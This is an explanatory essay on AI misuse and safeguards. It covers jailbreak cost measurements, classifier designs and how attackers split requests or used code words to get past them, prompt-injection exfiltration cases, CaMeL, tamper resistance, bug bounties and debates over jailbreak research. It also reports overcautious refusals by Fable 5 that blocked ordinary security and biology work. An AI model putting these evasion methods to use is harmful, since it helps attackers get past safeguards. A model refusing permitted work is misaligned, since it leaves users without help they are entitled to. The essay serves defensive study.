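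An attacker who can't jailbreak one closed model can also try another, and FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 showed how much the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how they estimated this cost.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They made 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They tested the attacks on requests about hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

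| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the tester's 500 attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The prices are mostly fees for using the models. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, describes them as the API credits spent for each jailbreak found. They don't include the work of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, warns that they measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. A buyer might pay much more for a working jailbreak, or nothing if somebody has posted it online. Anyone who has one can keep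 using it until the developer blocks it.

The $14,200 is a lower bound for someone who searches in the same random way. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues think these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

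One detail of FAR.AI's method supports the substitution argument. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the requests and to answer every one. They turned its answers into lists of the harmful information a good answer should contain, and a closed model's answer had to include at least half of the items on the list. An attacker with that copy of DeepSeek could therefore have got similar information for each request without jailbreaking Grok or Gemini. The test can't show whether Grok's or Gemini's answers were better, because answers earned no credit for anything DeepSeek left out.

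The low prices also weaken the argument, because they show that attackers can turn to other closed models as well as open ones. For someone without a server, jailbreaking Grok for $58 may be easier than running an open model. FAR.AI concludes that every developer should meet a minimum standard. Such a standard would help most with tasks that open models can't yet do.

### Using weak and strong models together

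An attacker can use open and closed models together, a possibility the substitution argument leaves out. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who split up a harmful task, giving the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a strong closed model and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weak open one. On tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone.

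An attacker can combine a closed model with a weaker open one without jailbreaking the closed model, because each request the closed model receives is acceptable. The open model does not need to be near the frontier. Open models can therefore make closed models more useful to attackers instead of replacing them. Better refusal training does little to prevent this. Comparing the best open model with the best closed model also understates what an attacker with access to both can do.

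### Three attackers choose a route

A rational attacker picks the cheapest route that is good enough for the task:

attacker's cost = lowest cost among the routes that are good enough

Better safeguards on a model raise the attacker's cost only if that model is the cheapest way to do the task, and only up to the cost of the next cheapest way. Suppose a jailbreak of a poorly protected closed model costs $58, an open model costs $1,000 to run, and a jailbreak of a well-protected closed model costs $15,000. If all three can do the task, fixing the poorly protected model raises the attacker's cost from $58 to $1,000. Further work on either closed model adds nothing, because the attacker can use the open one. If only the well-protected model can do the task, every dollar its developer adds to the price of a jailbreak raises the attacker's cost by a dollar.

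Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. Three invented attackers show how these attributes affect the choice between jailbreaking a commercial model and downloading another. The first is a romance scammer with little skill or money who needs fluent messages every day. The second is a ransomware gang with money, servers and skilled members, which needs to find flaws that a well-defended company hasn't fixed. The third is a small extremist group with some money and plenty of time but little laboratory experience, which needs help with experiments that keep failing.

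In this example, only the best-protected closed models are currently good enough for the gang and the extremists, and open models will match today's closed models in six months. The prices are again invented.

| Attacker | Cheapest sufficient route now | Cheapest sufficient route in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scammer | An ordinary chatbot account, without a jailbreak ($20 a month) | The same |
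| Ransomware gang | Jailbreak a well-protected closed model ($15,000) | Jailbreak a newer closed model ($15,000 or more) |
| Extremist group | Jailbreak a well-protected closed model ($15,000) | Run an open model ($1,000) |

Open models make no difference to the scammer, who never needed a jailbreak. They help the extremists permanently, because the experiment will be no harder in six months than it is today. The safeguards on closed models made the extremists wait, which is valuable if the police find them or they give up in the meantime, but they may come back later.

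The gang is in a different position because its targets can improve. If defenders use today's closed models to find and fix flaws in their software, the gang will find fewer flaws with an open model that reaches the same level six months later. It then needs a newer closed model, so that model's safeguards matter again.

This works only if defenders use the time. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They still have to fix those vulnerabilities and get the fixes to users, and the Firefox experiment shows how an attacker can exploit even a short delay between those steps. A company that installs updates once a year barely benefits from a six-month head start, so the open model is good enough for an attacker who targets that company.

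The substitution argument is thus correct about the scammer, will become correct about the extremists, and may never become correct about the gang.

### Why the argument fails for manipulation

An attacker's own copy of an open model can't open the mailbox of the accountant in the earlier example or recommend a dishwasher to shoppers, however good open models become. Attackers with these aims have only a few good alternatives to hijacking the assistant, such as phishing or paying for advertisements. Better protection for the assistant therefore makes their aims harder to achieve, until one of these alternatives becomes easier than hijacking.

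A private copy does let an attacker test attacks in advance. If the accountant's assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and try thousands of planted texts on it without anyone noticing. They can also run software that uses the model's parameters to search for a text that works. If the assistant runs on a closed model, testing on an open one is less useful, because attacks developed against weaker models rarely carried over to more robust ones in Gray Swan's contest.

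Companies choosing a model for an assistant should consider that open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker of hijacking, and that attackers can practice on them privately and for free. But a company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send its customers' data to an AI developer, and it can test the model as thoroughly as attackers can.

An open model can itself be the means of attack. Someone could publish an altered model with a hidden behaviour, such as recommending a particular shop, and wait for companies to build assistants on it. The victims would then be running the attacker's model, which jailbreaking a commercial model would not achieve.

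### The dispute over open release

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, its developer has to judge the danger before releasing it. GLM-5.3 intensified the dispute over how dangerous such releases are. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic published its own warning in September. Both companies sell closed models and would gain if governments restricted open ones.

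Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, has the opposite interest. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

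Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed settling such disputes by estimating marginal risk. This is the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology, so it applies the idea of uplift to the decision to release a model. Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
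2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They assessed earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Many studies showed that a model could produce something harmful but didn't compare the model with existing tools.

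The framework can be tested on the Firefox experiment. The threat is a criminal who works backwards from a published fix. Skilled hackers already do this by hand, and browsers already defend against it with automatic updates. The evidence of added risk is fairly strong, because GLM-5.3 did the work for about $1,000 per version. A full comparison would also need the cost of the same work by a human expert and by older open models. In a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took complete control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Mozilla could protect its users by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. The main uncertainty is whether criminals will do what the researchers did.

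The marginal risk framework is more informative than arguing about whether open models are good or bad, but it has weaknesses. Zhang, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, points out that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Delangue might compare GLM-5.3 with all the hacking tools that criminals already have, while Anthropic might compare it with a world in which only closed models have these abilities, so they could agree on every test result and still disagree about the marginal risk.

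The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose every new open model makes a certain crime 10% more common than the previous one. Each release looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but after 12 releases the crime is about three times as common (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). Developers can avoid overlooking this increase by measuring against a fixed date as well as against the latest model.

Developers of open models can also use jailbreaks of closed models as an excuse, and developers of closed models can use the existence of open ones.

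Kapoor and colleagues are right that critics should provide evidence of added risk. But some evidence appears only after release, when people modify the model, connect it to new tools or find uses that no tester tried. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can add a classifier or withdraw it. The release of an open model can't be undone, so its developer has to estimate the risk correctly the first time. Openness also has lasting benefits, as AISI acknowledges, because people can adapt the model, study its parameters and rely on it without fear that the developer will change it. Since a delay only postpones these benefits, a developer has good reason to wait when the risk is both serious and uncertain. Z.ai's two weeks gave defenders little time to prepare.

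## Which safeguards each threat calls for

Every safeguard changes the answer to at least one of the five questions in a threat model. With a closed model, someone who wants harmful content needs an account, and every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore check who the user is, block the request, review earlier ones and close the account. When an attacker tries to manipulate an assistant, the attacker may have no account, the request may look ordinary, and the person logged in is usually the victim. The defender has to assume that some attacks will manipulate the assistant, and limit what it can do when that happens. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it at release, so the developer has to build safeguards into the model before then.

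### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic has published the most detail about classifiers against jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company built the first version, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is forbidden.
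2. A model without refusal training writes thousands of requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so the training data includes disguised requests.
4. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second one updates its judgement with every piece of text the model produces and can cut an answer off halfway.

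To cover a new danger, the developers edit the rules and generate new examples.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs help with most of them. Suppose a jailbreak gives a full answer to 60% of questions and a project needs ten such answers. If the questions are independent and the attacker can't retry, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

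Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product. A more practical version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers and needed 23.7% more computing. It stopped 95% of a large set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The contestants had not attacked this version, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak and the small increase in refusals are results from different systems. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty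 programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the original design. Attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text, or had the model answer in code words. A classifier that receives only the answer can't detect that a "food flavouring" stands for a dangerous chemical, so the new classifier evaluates each answer together with the question.

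Reading both took about 50% more computing than the old system, so the researchers added a probe that screens exchanges first and takes little computing. The probe checks the model's internal activity as it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing but doesn't block the user. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and, by Anthropic's estimate, adds about 1% to computing costs.

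Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the normal detail. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but one contest is weak evidence of how much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. FAR.AI later failed to find one for Fable 5, which is useful outside support, although its attacks didn't adapt to the model's answers.

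### Fable 5 and the problem of dual use

It is harder to write such rules for hacking, since defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
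| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A penetration tester and a burglar may send the same high-risk request. The tester has the target owner's consent, but the text of the request can't prove it. Account checks can supply some of that information. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved partners, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field looser biology safeguards on several models. These checks favour people with an employer to vouch for them over students and independent researchers. They also fail if someone steals an approved account, as the Storm-2139 group did to Microsoft's customers.

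The safety margin applies to everyone else, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it was loosely related to security. Another researcher set off the safeguards by asking for secure code. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that developers couldn't use Fable 5 to check the programs that control cryptocurrency, where a missed flaw can cost users their money.

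These complaints come from the first days and don't show how often ordinary users ran into the safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of what users lose when they do. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The diverted tasks may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

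Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists more than programmers. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help a malicious user and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent there, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Kelly, who writes for a company selling rival safeguards, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.1 interrupts coding sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5 did.

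Anthropic also tried hiding one set of safeguards from users. In an explanation that Willison reproduces, the company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company soon apologised and made the safeguards visible. Hiding them may have slowed attackers, but honest users couldn't tell why their answers had become worse.

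### Monitoring, bans and lost privacy

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 seek help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. A developer that banned everyone after one flag would ban about 50 innocent users for each attacker.

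A company can detect misuse better by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Each variation looks like a single odd question, so the attack is visible only in the series. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to detect across many requests. For this reason, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days. By default, its staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can see flagged conversations, and a log that they can't alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless it has flagged the data or the law requires keeping it.

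This changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations were already stored, but it mattered to companies that had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements, with no way to opt out. A promise that nobody will read stored data is weaker protection than not storing it, because a thief could still steal the data or a court could order the developer to hand it over.

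Customers objected to the retention requirement, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to relax it in September. The headline slightly overstates the change. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default, though eligible companies can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Real-time classifiers still apply to everyone. The exemption is sensible because Anthropic knows who these customers are and has less need to search their traffic for anonymous attackers, but it makes a slow attack by one of their employees harder to detect.

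### Why these measures miss the manipulation threat

When the accountant's hijacked email agent sent payroll records to a stranger, it used her account. If the developer bans that account, she loses access and the attacker can still email someone else. Account checks would not have prevented the attack either, because she is who she says she is.

A harm classifier might also miss the attack, because accountants routinely send payroll records to outside firms. Even if the classifier reads the whole exchange, including the planted email, one trained on weapons and malware isn't trained to detect a change in whose instructions the model follows. Developers can train a different classifier to detect injected instructions, and measurements of hijacking suggest that such safeguards help, but a separate classifier doesn't fix the model's own role confusion.

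Bans help in some cases. A developer can close the account of someone who practises hijacking on their own agent, or of a user who attacks the company behind a chatbot. But against an outsider who attacks through a web page, the operator needs protection that still works after the model has been hijacked.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a design with this property. It uses privilege separation, an old principle of computer security. One part of the system reads untrusted material but can't act, and a separate part decides on actions without ever reading that material.

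Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

1. A privileged model reads only her request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it. This model never sees the notes.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools.
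3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the action breaks the policy, it stops or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's mailbox. The line may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything, and the program has no step for deleting. The attacker would do better to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then run exactly as written and send the document to the attacker. The labels exist to prevent this. If the policy lets the document go only to people who already have access to it, the interpreter won't send it to anyone else.

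CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with this protection in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker. This is a large advantage over defences that fail once someone invents a new attack.

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing the material, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on the text. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Someone has to write a policy for each tool, and a careless policy lets data out. CaMeL's results come from simulated workplaces, as is common in this field. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they do attacks.

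CaMeL controls actions but doesn't check whether an answer is true. If the meeting notes contain a lie, the quarantined model may repeat it in a summary. So the design doesn't stop paid articles from pushing a dishwasher up an AI search engine's rankings. To deal with those, an AI search company has to choose its sources more carefully and show users each source's author.

### Asking the user first

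An agent can also ask for permission before it acts. This would have helped the accountant if the request had made clear that payroll records were about to go to an unknown address. The software around the agent should write the request, because a deceived agent may describe the action as harmless.

People who see many such requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved hundreds of requests without trouble has little reason to study the next one. Even people who pay attention may miss an attack, since most participants in Ryu and colleagues' small experiments missed the security holes in manipulated code.

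Asking the user to confirm works best for rare actions that they can't undo, such as a payment to a new recipient. For everything else, operators benefit more from removing permissions the agent doesn't need. If the accountant's agent only has to list open supplier queries, it doesn't need access to payroll.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot monitor or ban users of a downloaded model, because their requests never reach the developer. The developer could supply a classifier with the model, but users can delete it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

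**Filtering the training data** means removing dangerous material before the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering had little effect on their performance on unrelated subjects. The models resisted relearning the removed knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

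Bengio and colleagues consider filtering training data more promising for complex dangers such as weapon development than for simple ones such as offensive text. They add that developers can't be sure of finding every harmful document in a huge dataset. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because removing everything useful to hackers would leave a model poor at programming.

**Tamper resistance** is meant to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone retrains it. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated tampering and reported that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues (2024) then found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples differently, could defeat defences of this kind. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues cite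 research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed it. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't release a dangerous model in the hope that it will resist tampering.

**Tests before release** can give a developer a reason not to publish a model, though they can't stop misuse. A useful test has to imitate what attackers will do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and this supported the decision to release. Such a test covers only the methods the testers think of, and attackers who have downloaded the model can use better ones years later.

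### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounty programmes show which failures companies treat as repairable.

Google set up a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. It pays for attacks that make an assistant act against its user, such as a planted instruction that unlocks someone's door or sends a summary of their email to a stranger. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks or for an injection that only changes what the model says to the person who typed it. Google asks people to report bad content through the product's feedback button. It says that fixing such content takes long-term work on trends across many reports, which doesn't suit quick payments to individuals.

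**OpenAI** excluded jailbreaks from its general programme in 2023, arguing that model safety issues aren't bugs that engineers can fix one by one. It has made exceptions for biology, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that answered all of its test questions. In March 2026 it added a safety programme that pays for third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time, but ordinary jailbreaks remain excluded.

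Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks more readily. It paid out $95,000 in its first contest for the Constitutional Classifiers, and it now invites reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the platform HackerOne. It wants to fix major jailbreaks before malicious users find them. It has been less clear about injections. In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that planted text could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account, a weakness that later reappeared in Claude Cowork. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope, then said this had been a mistake and such leaks were in scope.

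The companies' policies are more alike than they seem, because they mostly pay for reports that lead to a repair. When a hijacked agent leaks email, an engineer can often close the route the data took. A single jailbroken answer usually has no lasting fix. A universal jailbreak of a classifier falls in between, since the developer can retrain the classifier against it, as Anthropic did against Amazon's much narrower technique. The excluded jailbreaks still need some other channel that somebody reads, because thousands of similar low-value reports can be a sign of a serious problem.

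The table sets each defence against the threats it can and can't reduce.

| Defence | Harmful content, closed model | Harmful content, open-weight model | Manipulation of an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops open requests, but jailbreaks get past it | Users can remove it | Helps only if the injected action looks harmful |
| Harm classifiers | Make universal jailbreaks rare and costly; block some legitimate work | Users can delete them | Can miss ordinary-looking actions |
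| Account checks | Let verified professionals do dual-use work; fail if someone steals an account | Unavailable | Little use, as the attacker may have no account |
| Monitoring and bans | Catch repeated attempts and long campaigns, at a cost in privacy | Unavailable | Catch attackers who practise on their own accounts; banning the user punishes the victim |
| Filtering training data | Possible, but removes useful knowledge too | The most promising protection for biology | No effect on ordinary actions |
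| Tamper resistance | Not needed while the developer keeps the parameters | Unreliable so far | No direct effect |
| Tests before release | Show how strong the other safeguards must be | The last chance to hold the model back | Measure how often known attacks succeed |
| Privilege separation | Little use, because the attacker gives the orders | Little use, because the attacker controls the software | Limits the damage even if a model is fooled; doesn't stop false answers |
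| Human confirmation | No use, because the attacker would agree | No use | Good for rare, serious actions; weak if frequent |

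## What jailbreak research should study

Companies mostly pay for reports that lead to a fix, but academics can study what they like, and many invent new jailbreaks. Some critics say this work teaches little, and others say it assumes the wrong attackers. Its defenders reply that jailbreaks show how well developers control their models, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Rando's case against most new jailbreaks

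The security researcher Javier Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), compares the field to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed to label photographs slightly more accurately than the previous winner. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers already know that people can get past refusal training by changing how they put a request.
2. Most new papers vary a known method, such as role-play, and report a success rate a few points higher.
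3. A variation of this kind doesn't reveal a new reason why safeguards fail.
4. The same researchers could learn more by working on something else.

Rando concludes that researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. An earlier draft of *Do not write that jailbreak paper* supports the third premise with the history of buffer overflows, in which an attacker takes control of a program by feeding it more data than it set aside memory for. After the classic article on the technique, the papers that mattered introduced a fundamentally different way to exploit the flaw or a defence against it. Security researchers didn't write hundreds of papers that each presented one more overflow. Rando adds that people who test models still use GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly improved successors.

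He makes exceptions for researchers who break a defence that its makers call robust, provided their requests violate the policy the defence enforces. He also wants people to explore new kinds of system, such as agents. Breaking a patched model again with a small change to the old attack doesn't qualify as an exception, because everyone knows the patch left the underlying weakness in place.

In the version on ICLR Blogposts, an essay site run by a machine-learning conference, Rando answers objections he has heard since. Some told him that researchers can't judge the importance of their own work, because everyone believes their paper is the exception, so reviewers should help. He agrees, but still thinks essays like his make people reflect. Others said that even small advances bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this too, but would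 rather bring those people to problems where their work would make more difference.

The last objection is that systems are getting harder to break. Rando agrees but attributes most of the improvement to the components that companies put around closed models. He says these components protect users but leave the worst case unsolved, and that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone understands the problem better. Later events mostly fit his answer. Claude Fable 5, with classifiers around it, withstood FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks, while simple techniques usually worked on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that users can run without classifiers.

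The third premise is true of most individual papers but less true of many papers taken together. Zhu and colleagues needed 28 jailbreaks to find that ciphers reduce a model's accuracy much more than other techniques do. A variation can also be useful even if it teaches scientists nothing about why refusals fail. For example, companies that pay to use Grok would want to know that simple combinations of public techniques jailbreak it. But that is a reason to test products and report bugs, and Rando's complaint is about research papers.

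### Ordinary attackers and optimised attacks

The abstract of Ivan Evtimov's talk *How (not) to hack AI?* criticises the choice of attacker. He gave the talk on 19 July 2025 at *DIG-BUGS*, a workshop that Doan, Boenisch and colleagues organised at ICML, another machine-learning conference. InfoconDB's undated biography, *Ivan Evtimov*, describes him as a Meta researcher who led the red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) of the company's Llama 3 model.

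Evtimov points out that an attacker typically needs software to work out which pixels to change to fool an image classifier, while anyone can write a misleading message to a chatbot. He accepts that researchers should sometimes study the worst case, an attacker with advanced optimisation software, but thinks such studies take up too large a share of the literature. He says researchers have mostly ignored attackers who work through a conversation, although these are very common.

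He also distrusts the success rates. Developers have moved away from models that refuse and lecture, so a model may answer a question on an old test because its developer now permits the answer. The test still counts that answer as a successful jailbreak.

Evtimov also thinks research on agents should focus more on whether an assistant passes on private data it has just been given than on whether it recites its training data. He criticizes early papers on hijacking for describing the attacker badly, but says newer benchmarks do better.

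There is good reason to test conversations as well as single messages. GAO's investigators got their plans by following up on the chatbots' replies. In Cisco's test, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time in conversations, depending on the model, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cisco's report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that the two methods also expose different failures. Cisco sells security products, but its results are in line with GAO's.

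The claim about proportions is harder to assess because the abstract contains no count of papers. Optimised attacks also matter more than one would expect from how rare they are. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the most effective attack on Anthropic's classifiers was automated. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol using attacks that didn't adapt to the model's answers, but AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got this model to help with cyberattacks. Only one person has to find such an attack, because others can copy or buy it.

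Under the manipulation threat, the worst case may be the normal one, because someone who plants text on a popular page can practise privately and publish only what works. We would learn little about that person from studying amateurs in conversation, or about a bored teenager from studying optimised attacks. Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by stating which attacker they have in mind and choosing the method to match.

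### Jailbreaks as a test of control

Rando's earlier draft also contains a reason to study jailbreaks that doesn't depend on harm. They help to measure, in his words, "how good are we at creating LLMs that behave the way we want". Spelled out, the argument has these steps:

1. Developers want their models to refuse certain requests and train them to do so.
2. People keep finding inputs that make the models comply.
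3. Current training therefore doesn't reliably produce behaviour that developers intend.
4. Developers use similar training for other behaviour, such as telling the truth or staying within an assigned task.
5. That behaviour is therefore unreliable too.

Evtimov's point about outdated tests applies to the first step. If the developer permits the answer, getting it shows nothing about control, so a researcher has to check the developer's current rules before calling an answer a failure.

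The third step depends on what "reliably" means. Someone who jailbreaks a model may try thousands of inputs and need only one success. A model that fails on one carefully chosen input in 10,000 could still behave well for nearly everyone who isn't attacking it. That one failure is still serious if the attacker wants a weapon. But for an assistant that should tell its own user the truth, how often it fails in ordinary use matters more.

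A model's failure to refuse is even weaker evidence about its other behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found that a model can follow the operator's instructions better than a rival and still be easier to jailbreak. A failure to refuse is a warning, but developers have to test other behaviour separately.

None of the five steps involves harm, so the argument should also work for harmless requests, as long as somebody really wanted the model to refuse them. Nikolić and colleagues did something close to this with mathematics questions when they measured the jailbreak tax. The advantage of such experiments is that researchers can publish every prompt and check every answer against a key.

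Jailbreak tests that use harmless rules, such as a rule against answering algebra questions, also have limits. A company presumably puts much more effort into training refusals about weapons than a research team puts into training refusals about algebra, so a model's failure to refuse algebra questions is poor evidence of how well the best available training works. A model may also have good reasons to make an exception to a minor rule. Suppose an operator tells a tutoring assistant not to give away answers, and a student writes that the homework was due yesterday and she wants to see her mistake. Many teachers would show her. An assistant that does the same has failed only if the operator meant the rule to have no exceptions.

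With those conditions, the argument still holds when the requests are harmless, but it supports only some jailbreak research. Training is already known to be unreliable, so the most useful work explains why a failure happens, as Ye and colleagues did by tracing prompt injection to role confusion. Researchers also need to test the model separately from the classifiers around it. If a classifier blocks a dangerous answer, the service worked as the developer intended even though the model failed. Outsiders can easily run separate tests on an open-weight model, but they need the developer's help with a closed one.

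### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework for open models, argued in 2024 that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own, because misuse depends on context. A persuasive email may be marketing or phishing, and the model that writes it usually lacks the information to distinguish them, as with the romance scammer's love letter. On this view, most of the protection has to come from outside the model, for example from spam filters and checks by banks.

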